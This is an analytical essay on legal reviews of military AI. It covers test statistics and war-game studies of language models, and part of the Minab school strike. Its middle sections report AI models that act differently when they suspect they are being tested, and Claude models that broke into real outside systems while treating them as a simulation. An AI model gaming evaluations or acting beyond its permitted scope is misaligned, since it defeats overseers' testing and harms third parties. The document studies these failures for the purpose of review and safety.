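The brigade's decision-support system doesn't fire anything, so it may not count as a weapon. But Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which lawyers now define as non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A "method" is the way forces use weapons or means, such as sending drones in swarms.

Buchan treats Iron Dome as one weapon system because every step from spotting a rocket to shooting it down is automated. He classes software that only makes recommendations as a means of warfare if it helps people identify targets. His examples are three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel proposes buildings as targets. People make the final decisions, but Buchan thinks all three systems need review. By his reasoning, the brigade's system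 does too. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what software does instead of its form, and holds that "code can be a weapon". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so comparable American software might enter service without a review.

The limits of this category are harder to define. Buchan exempts software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, but a map that shows a clinic as empty ground can also get people killed. An army might use the same language model to translate intercepted calls and to write menus. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons for criteria that could identify which AI tools deserve scrutiny. A workable test would be whether a wrong output could change which target an army attacks. That test would require a review of the model's use for translation but not for menus.

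### Updates and new surroundings

A bullet doesn't change after a reviewer approves it, so the approval stays valid. Developers change software constantly, and Article 36 applies only to what is "new", so reviewers need to know which changes require another review. Buchan would require one after a material change, such as turning a program that guards a state's own networks into one that pursues intruders onto theirs. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count as material. Britain's stated policy is stricter and requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan thinks the law does not require.

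His test is difficult to apply to systems that learn from data. Engineers who retrain a model to recognise a new type of military lorry may also change how it labels buses, and nobody can tell whether they have by looking at the update. To find out whether the update is material, reviewers would have to test the new version, which is most of the work of a new review. The test is even harder to apply to a system that keeps learning in the field, because the system may differ from the approved version before anyone has looked at it.

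Software can become dangerous in a new place even if it hasn't changed. According to the ICRC, armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but the constraints are loosening on where the weapons may be used and against what. Trials against ships at sea provide very little evidence of how a weapon would perform in a harbour town. Buchan's test concerns changes to the weapon, so it might not cover a move from sea to town, but the British policy would, because the use has changed.

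Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, trace part of the difficulty to the law itself. The law requires attackers to warn civilians, for example, but it doesn't define an effective warning or list the circumstances that excuse an attacker from giving one. Reviewers can confirm that a system is able to send a warning, but they can't confirm in a laboratory that the warning will be good enough in a particular place and time. Sari and Evans also distinguish two tasks that people give to machines: making factual determinations, such as labelling an object a lorry, and making legal ones, such as labelling it a lawful target. Reviewers of weapons such as rifles have never had to assess legal determinations made by the weapon itself.

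British guidance on military AI gives reviewers little help with this. Sari and Evans found that its main document devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and that its passages on assurance omit legal matters. Companies have no duty to build products that comply with the law of war. The Ministry of Defence may therefore discover a legal fault only when a system is nearly finished, and then face an expensive redesign or risk using it anyway.

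### Predicting a system and understanding it

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates two properties that people often confuse. Predictability is how well someone can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it.

A system can be understandable without being predictable, or vice versa. A landmine is easy to understand, since pressure on a plate sets off a charge, but the soldier who buries it can't predict who will step on it. The brigade's system is predictable on average but impossible to explain.

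Understanding how a system works is most useful to a reviewer when the system will be used in conditions it wasn't tested in. Suppose a system identifies command posts correctly in every test, but engineers find that it does so by counting parked vans. Any lawyer could then see that it will mistake a busy market for a command post. Without the engineers' explanation, reviewers could discover this only if they happened to test the system on a market.

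Later guidance has kept both demands. Buchan wants technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to limit it to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, and reject it if these limits don't work. He warns that when a system distinguishes civilians from combatants very accurately and nobody can explain how, its success may be "more luck than judgement". Enough testing can rule out luck, but not the greater danger that the system relies on a cue, like the vans, that gives the right answer in the tests but won't hold in the war.

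Reviewers who insisted on a full explanation would have to reject every superhuman system, including those that would spare civilians. They could accept prediction instead, but they would then need to know how much testing a prediction requires.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a system has the same probability p of recommending an unlawful strike in every trial. Suppose also that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. The probability that it gets through n trials without a single unlawful recommendation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, reviewers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

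(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Reviewers need about 30,000 clean tests to support a claim of fewer than one unlawful strike in 10,000.

Each failure raises the requirement.

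| Unlawful recommendations in the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the system is safe, though people often read it that way. If a manufacturer could keep resubmitting a system that was only just too dangerous, with fresh trials each time, it would have a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. A good system can also fail. A weapon with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still make at least one unlawful recommendation in 30,000 trials about 26% of the time.

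The law of war doesn't set one in 10,000, or any other figure, as an acceptable error rate. About 60 trials without an error would be enough to show that a system errs less often than a staff that is wrong 5% of the time. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a machine is better than its operators, but much harder to show that it almost never fails. The stricter figure matters at scale, because a command that attacked a thousand targets a day with an error rate of one in 10,000 would still carry out an unlawful strike about every ten days.

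The trials also take a lot of labor, because each one needs a correct answer to compare with the system's. If lawyers and analysts spent a total of two hours on each case, 30,000 cases would take about 33 years of one person's working time. If they noticed only 80% of unlawful recommendations, the trials would need 37,500 cases with no detected errors to support the same claim. Proportionality judgments may have no agreed answer, so the calculation applies best to factual questions, such as whether a building is a headquarters.

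### How the calculation fails

Test cases are often less independent than they look. An army might test a system on 30,000 images, 100 from each of 300 drone flights. If the system tends to get a flight's images all right or all wrong, because they share the same light and landscape, the army has something closer to 300 trials. Even with no failures, the rule of three then supports only a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 100.

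Cases missing from the tests are a worse problem, because more testing of the same kind doesn't reveal them. Suppose 1% of the buildings a system assesses in war are workshops sheltering displaced families, the tests included none, and the system wrongly recommends striking one in ten of them. These mistakes alone produce one unlawful recommendation in 1,000 cases, ten times the rate that the clean trials seemed to rule out. Buchan mentions training data that are incomplete, biased or artificially generated, and test data can have the same faults. A reviewer could demand a separate guarantee for each setting, but guaranteeing a rate below one in 10,000 in each of five settings would take 150,000 clean trials in total.

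The rule of three also assumes that dangerous cases turn up by chance, but an enemy who discovers one can create it repeatedly. Buchan's example is an attacker who alters a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. A weakness that affected one vehicle in a million during the trials might then affect every bus on a road. Reviewers should hire people to look for such weaknesses before the enemy does, but if those people find none, reviewers still won't know how often a determined enemy would succeed.

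Once a system is updated, it is no longer the one tested in the earlier trials. A developer who releases a new version every month would need 360,000 fresh trials a year to make the same claim about each version. Rerunning the old cases is much cheaper and will catch many new faults. But once engineers have adjusted the system to do well on those cases, a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

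These limits support Buchan's remedy of attaching strict conditions to approvals. He thinks reviewers should advise commanders on how to use complex technology lawfully, as well as decide whether they may have it. A useful approval would therefore state which version the reviewers tested, in what surroundings and against what kinds of target, so that a commander could tell when she was operating outside those conditions.

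### Models that consider whether they are in a test

Weapons reviews rely on the assumption that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. A bullet can't behave differently because it is being tested, but recent AI models can produce reasoning about whether they are in a test, and some evidence suggests that this reasoning affects what they do. Researchers call this evaluation awareness or test awareness.

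The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. Its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news account of the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

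The 96% figure covers how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which doesn't show that it believed this or acted on it. The model was also right, since it was in a test. The figure doesn't cover ordinary use. If the model considered the same possibility just as often in real work, test awareness would not distinguish the tests from real work, and the tests might still be representative.

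The worst case for a weapons reviewer is a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and seldom suspects one in the field. Apply the 96% to the 30,000 clean trials. Only 4% of them, or 1,200, would show how the system behaves when it suspects nothing, and the rule of three then gives

3/1,200 = 1/400

The reviewers thought they had shown a rate below one in 10,000, but for the behaviour that matters in war they have shown only a rate below one in 400. They would need 750,000 clean trials to support the original claim, assuming they could identify the 4% of runs in which the model does not suspect a test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it suspects nothing may also be unusually short or easy.

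It is much less certain whether real models behave this way. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A scoring model judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, and a weapons reviewer would need that estimate most.

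One small experiment suggests how much a system's behaviour could change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions disclosed that the task measured agents' behaviour. A review based only on the 7% would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold. The same disclosure made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they come from one artificial task.

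### Real computers mistaken for a simulation

A system may also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise, which can do direct harm. Anthropic examined four cases of this general kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine, and it was told it had no internet access. But a contractor had misconfigured the exercise, and the models reached the real internet and broke into other people's systems.

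Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. An internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 made the mistake most like a military targeting error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company's systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's.

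Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and had been reckless about possible harm. They also said they should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed.

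Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may make its models more likely to assume they are in one when unsure. An army would also have to train a targeting system mostly on simulators, exercises and recordings, because it can't stage real wars. Nobody has shown that such a system would mistake a war for an exercise, but weapons reviewers should test for it.

The incidents also show that a behaviour can be very rare overall but common in particular conditions. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs in total, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Those transcripts covered different models and tasks, so they don't give a failure rate for any one system. When researchers later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic had seen no sign of this in testing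 before release, because its tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

AISI had a separate incident with the same model in July 2026, this time after testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

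### What a weapons reviewer should do differently

None of these tests involved a weapon. The models were general-purpose agents doing computer tasks, and in the security exercises they had been assigned to break into a machine. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a military system would recommend an unlawful strike. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four cases had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In the simulated repeat, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, which is much less than 80% but still a lot.

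The findings are a concern for military systems that read instructions, draw on broad knowledge and plan over many steps. A system with better judgement than a brigade staff would probably do all three. The findings don't apply to a missile seeker that compares radar echoes with a stored pattern, because it can't reason about whether it is on a test range.

For systems that suspect they are being tested, reviewers should give clean trials less weight but still give failures full weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system has written that the scenario is simulated. This advice suits weapons reviews well, because a developer might use such a statement to dismiss an unlawful recommendation made in a test. A system that bombs simulated villages because it thinks they are simulated will be dangerous if it mistakes a real village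 for a simulated one.

A system's correct answers about the law are also weak evidence that it will follow the law. A model can answer questions about distinction correctly, and identify that an attack would harm real people, but still carry it out. Reviewers have to examine what the system recommends when it has a mission to complete, including missions it can't complete lawfully.

An army can reduce the gap between tests and use by running a system alongside its staff during real operations without acting on the output. Because the inputs are real, the system is less likely to treat them as an exercise. This is probably the most informative test available, but it requires a war or something close to one. The army also can't learn whether the system was right about the buildings it recommended striking unless someone enters them. The staff would have to make their own decisions independently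 of the system, or the comparison would measure its influence on them.

A reviewer can set some conditions of approval without predicting how the system will behave. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A reviewer could require a simple filter in front of the weapon, with a boundary the planner can't change. Someone would have to test the filter too, because people had set up the barrier wrongly in Anthropic's exercises.

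The public knows about the four incidents because Anthropic kept its records, searched about 481 million transcripts and published what it found. It also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine transcripts and interview employees. Article 36 does not give outsiders comparable access to weapons reviews.

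## Experiments with language models in war games and targeting tasks

Armies keep their weapons reviews secret, so most public evidence on how AI systems choose targets comes from university experiments. Researchers give a language model the role of a national leader or military planner, describe a war to it, and record what it orders. They nearly always use commercial models, so applying the results to an army's own software requires a separate argument.

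Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues introduced a war game design in 2024 that later experiments followed. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries, and the researchers scored how far each country's actions escalated the conflict. All five models they tested escalated in some runs, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. The code is still in use, though those models are long obsolete.

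### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted that code to test whether models would attack civilians. Each simulation starts when a country called Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour, Eastland. Six countries, all run by the same model, then act for 14 days, each choosing up to three actions a day from a list of 30. The list includes five strikes on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets such as a port, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital. The instructions tell the model to treat its decisions as if they affected real people, but don't mention the law of war.

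Any strike from the civilian list counts as a breach of distinction. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models mostly avoided attacking civilians, but less so as the war went on. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions, and a program choosing at random would strike civilians about 42 times. At least one country attacked civilians on 2.5% of days in the first four days, compared with 25% in the last five. For LLaMA-3.1, the rate in the last five days was 47%.

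Drinkall varied only one part of the scenario, the region named in the prompt. Moving the war between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect dual-use strikes for two models. Gemini-2.5 ordered 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 ordered 48% more in Eastern Europe. Drinkall concedes that the rest of the set-up probably influenced the results too, since half the options listed were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them.

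The study estimates deaths but doesn't score breaches of proportionality. It gives each type of dual-use or civilian target a fixed death count, averaged from three of the deadliest recent attacks on that kind of place. A bridge counts as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210, with the hospital figure raised mostly by one event that killed 471 people. (A refugee camp counts as 86 in the main text and 64 in the appendix, which lists slightly different targets.) By this measure, the average strike on a dual-use or civilian target would kill 16.5 people early in the war and 27.7 late in it. But the study doesn't assign targets a value for military advantage. A port counts as 19 deaths whether it is loading an invasion fleet or standing empty, so these figures can't show that a strike was excessive.

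The language model that refereed the game may also have contributed to the rise over time. It wrote the daily summary of events that all six countries received, and a grim summary could prompt a violent reply. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the dangers of war games in which language models help decide both what the players attempt and what happens.

A bad score on this test should worry a real command, because a model that picks the refugee camp when its entry warns of "extensive civilian harm" shouldn't be drafting strike options for a busy staff. A good score is much less informative, because the list already identifies every building. A simple filter with a register of hospitals and camps would stop the strikes that Drinkall counted, but it wouldn't have saved the furniture workshop, which the brigade's system had labelled a command post. The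 test also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often officers given the same list would choose the hospital.

### Nuclear crises against a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved simultaneously.

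Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates may overstate actual use. They count every action at or above a given rung, and Payne placed the *threat* of a strategic strike above the *use* of tactical weapons, so a model that only made the threat would count as having crossed the tactical threshold. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, uses the same percentage for signalling, which includes alerts and posturing. The paper also reports that both sides signalled in 95% of games.

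The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. The accidents happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent a technical failure or a misunderstood order.

The models mostly wrote about nuclear weapons as a means of pressure. Claude justified one large escalation by arguing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign on the last turn of one game as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Gemini threatened to launch against the enemy's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". A ladder that ranks actions by severity doesn't record the difference between GPT-5.2's plan and Gemini's threat. That difference is crucial under the law of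 targeting, because deliberately striking a city's population is unlawful at any level of escalation.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. Still, a command that tests a planning model only without time pressure could badly misjudge how it will behave when the enemy is due to leave in two hours.

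No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The rules of the game probably explain part of this, because each turn the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models were also playing characters, one of whom was described in the briefing as unpredictable and dramatic, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same roles. This is good evidence that the roles don't account for the differences between models, but it doesn't explain why they all escalated so far. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

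Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiment is more relevant to military staff who use a model to predict what an enemy will do. In one game, Gemini's output included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but Gemini still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and it lost to a nuclear attack that turn.

### Checklists written by lawyers

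*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to ordinary targeting. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and discarded any that the models seemed to remember. Each scenario includes a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military objective beside a protected building. Nine models recommended a course of action, and the researchers measured how often each model's recommendations complied with the law in cases where a violation was possible.

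Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 38.5%. Compressing the small models further to save memory made them much less compliant, and the weakest fell from 31% to 7.5%. This matters for a drone that has lost its radio link, because it can only use a model small enough to carry.

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The strongest models mostly erred in close cases, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also obeyed more of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a rule. A correlation across nine models is weak evidence for that. Järviniemi and colleagues' security tests also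 give reason for doubt, because models in them often attacked even when they could recognise the harm.

Some models refused to answer, and the refusals had little to do with the law. All three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. Military planners would find such a tool hard to rely on, because it might stop working when the war moved to another region.

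A score of 92% means 80 breaches in every 1,000 opportunities. Li and colleagues chose difficult cases, so a command shouldn't expect that rate on routine targets, but it is far higher than the one in 10,000 that weapons reviewers might want. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a system is safe. Matlin argues that war games can expose a model's failures but can't serve as a safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

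### One sentence in the prompt

Models may behave differently when they take a scenario for a game or a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of telling them they are being tested. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenario had 32 versions, with each of five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, set to low or high. Every model rated each version ten times as written and ten more times with one added sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

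That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The models mainly gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support for the war, and did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. An army that recorded only the lower scores might wrongly conclude that the models were giving more weight to civilian deaths.

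Chupilkin's scenario is about whether to start a war, which the law of targeting doesn't cover. The war's stated aim was to make another government change its policy. The UN Charter forbids war for that purpose, so the lawful answer was zero in all 32 versions. On that view, the models' answers were closer to the law when it was apparent that the scenario was a test.

The language of the prompt can matter just as much. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival with nuclear weapons. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, the rates were 40% and 0%. In that winning scenario, telling the model to reason in English about the English prompt raised the rate from 40% to 93%, while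 telling it to reason in Japanese about the same prompt produced a rate of 37%. The prompt never mentioned morality, but the model often did when reasoning in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in at least two-thirds of runs whatever the language. Allied officers who consulted the same model in different languages might therefore receive different advice about the same target.

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly. A model that launches in the game may be playing to win, so the experiment can't show whether it would make the same recommendation if it believed the war was real.

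The results also go out of date within months. The models Drinkall tested were already old when the study appeared, and even those Chupilkin tested predate Claude Mythos 5.2. A command would have to repeat these tests on the exact model version it used, in its own language and with its own instructions.

### When the machine may know better than the scorer

If a superhuman system broke a rule in one of these tests, it might have made an error or detected something its scorers had missed.

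In Drinkall's simulation, the hospital has only the properties on the list, so no model could discover that the enemy was using it as a headquarters. In a real war, a system that correctly detected munitions in a school would be right to treat the school as a military objective, but Drinkall's method would record it as a breach.

Fixed labels are a defensible way to score compliance with the rule of distinction, because once the facts are settled, the rule leaves no room for superior judgment. A brilliant planner might correctly predict that bombing a refugee camp would end the war early and save thousands of lives, but the attack would still be a crime. Scorers can recognise that without understanding the planner's strategy, as long as they know the target is a refugee camp. Scoring a superior planner is difficult only where the law itself calls for judgment, such as in deciding what a building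 is, which precautions are feasible and how much harm is excessive.

Li and colleagues deal with those questions by consulting experts. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, and three AI models applied them by majority vote. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were also among the nine models being tested and came first, second and fourth. Their rankings may be deserved, but independent judges would have been better. The checklists also set a ceiling on what the test can measure. Suppose each item has a yes-or-no answer and the lawyers are right about 95% of them. A system that is right 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would score

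0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923

A system that is right only 90% of the time but repeats every one of the lawyers' mistakes would score 95%, because it would agree with them on the 90% it gets right and the 5% they get wrong. It would therefore outscore the better system. Near the top of the scale, such a test rewards agreement with the lawyers more than good judgment, and developers who trained a model to raise its score would be training it to copy the lawyers' errors.

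The rules of Payne's and Touchent's games determine who wins, but a win doesn't necessarily reflect good judgment. Touchent designed the game so that launching always guarantees victory, which makes Claude's restraint in Japanese the inferior move under its rules. Most readers will think restraint was the better decision, but the game's results can't show whether they are right.

Scorers can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents a model with the same attack twice, swapping the two sides the second time. In one example, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit a single suspected militant and kills 106 civilians. The model condemned the attack whether Saudi Arabia or Yemen carried it out, but in the Yemeni version it also questioned the scenario's premise. If a model's legal verdict changes when only the nationalities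 do, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, however capable the model is. But a model that makes the same mistake about both countries will pass. The check can also mislead if the swap changes relevant facts. Saudi Arabia and Yemen have different air forces, and a well-informed system might have good reason to doubt that Yemen had dropped such a bomb.

A more promising approach, which none of these studies takes, would be to build a simulated town in which the designers know what every building is, and give the system only the drone footage, radio traffic and contradictory reports that a real staff would have. If the system bombed a workshop that the lawyers would have spared, the designers could look up whether it was really a headquarters, without having to follow the system's reasoning. Over many towns, they could measure whether the system identified targets better than officers given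 the same evidence. The results would still depend on how closely the simulated towns resembled real ones, and the test would cover only questions of fact, not proportionality.

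## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States military's record of the building was about ten years out of date. American forces were using AI to help choose targets that day, so many people soon suspected the software. The public evidence points mostly to old data that nobody checked, but it doesn't show what the software did with that data.

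### The strike and its victims

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The fullest account of the morning is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story that draws on interviews, video and satellite images. At about 9:40 a.m., staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

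Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the attack, puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, with 170 to 264 pupils in the building. In its account, three missiles hit in quick succession, and the second struck the prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

Fragments and video suggest that the missiles were Tomahawks, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, still said in late June, "I don't think it was us."

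Death tolls differ, partly because most foreign reporters could not enter Iran and the government shut down the internet on the first day of the war. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, spent months identifying victims from public sources. A letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), uses higher figures. KEYT, a California television station, and AP give different versions of the Iranian state media count. The most recent figures are in O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published on November 26.

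| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 named, up to 168 in all | 123 named |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, according to KEYT | 182 | 168 |
| Senators' letter of July 13 | At least 175 | About 120 |
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable because other people can check the names behind it, though a list of names only sets a minimum. The state media count gives 168 as the total in one version and as the number of children in the other, so somebody has probably confused the two.

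### A naval base that had become a school

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been visible online for years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's records on foreign military sites, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly worked out the strike coordinates from that label without checking it against current images.

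One analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, and a letter published by Senator Kaine's office says the military kept revalidating it as a target.

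The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school had already been separate from the base for at least three years. The old pictures should have shown the fence and the playground. Newer pictures would have helped, but the more basic problem seems to be that nobody checked the old ones to see whether the site was still a base.

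The label itself is also in some doubt. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Later reports suggest that commanders had reason to distrust their target list. Three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that two of the sources said the motive was "expediency", as the officers did not want to delay the target lists for the start of the war. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence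 behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but no outsider has established whether Central Command skipped it.

The military also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which ended its work updating the list.

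### Maven and Claude

The argument centres on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that helps plan strikes, though people still approve them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that the Pentagon used to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Data fusion combines satellite images, intercepted signals and database records so that staff don't have to search each source separately.

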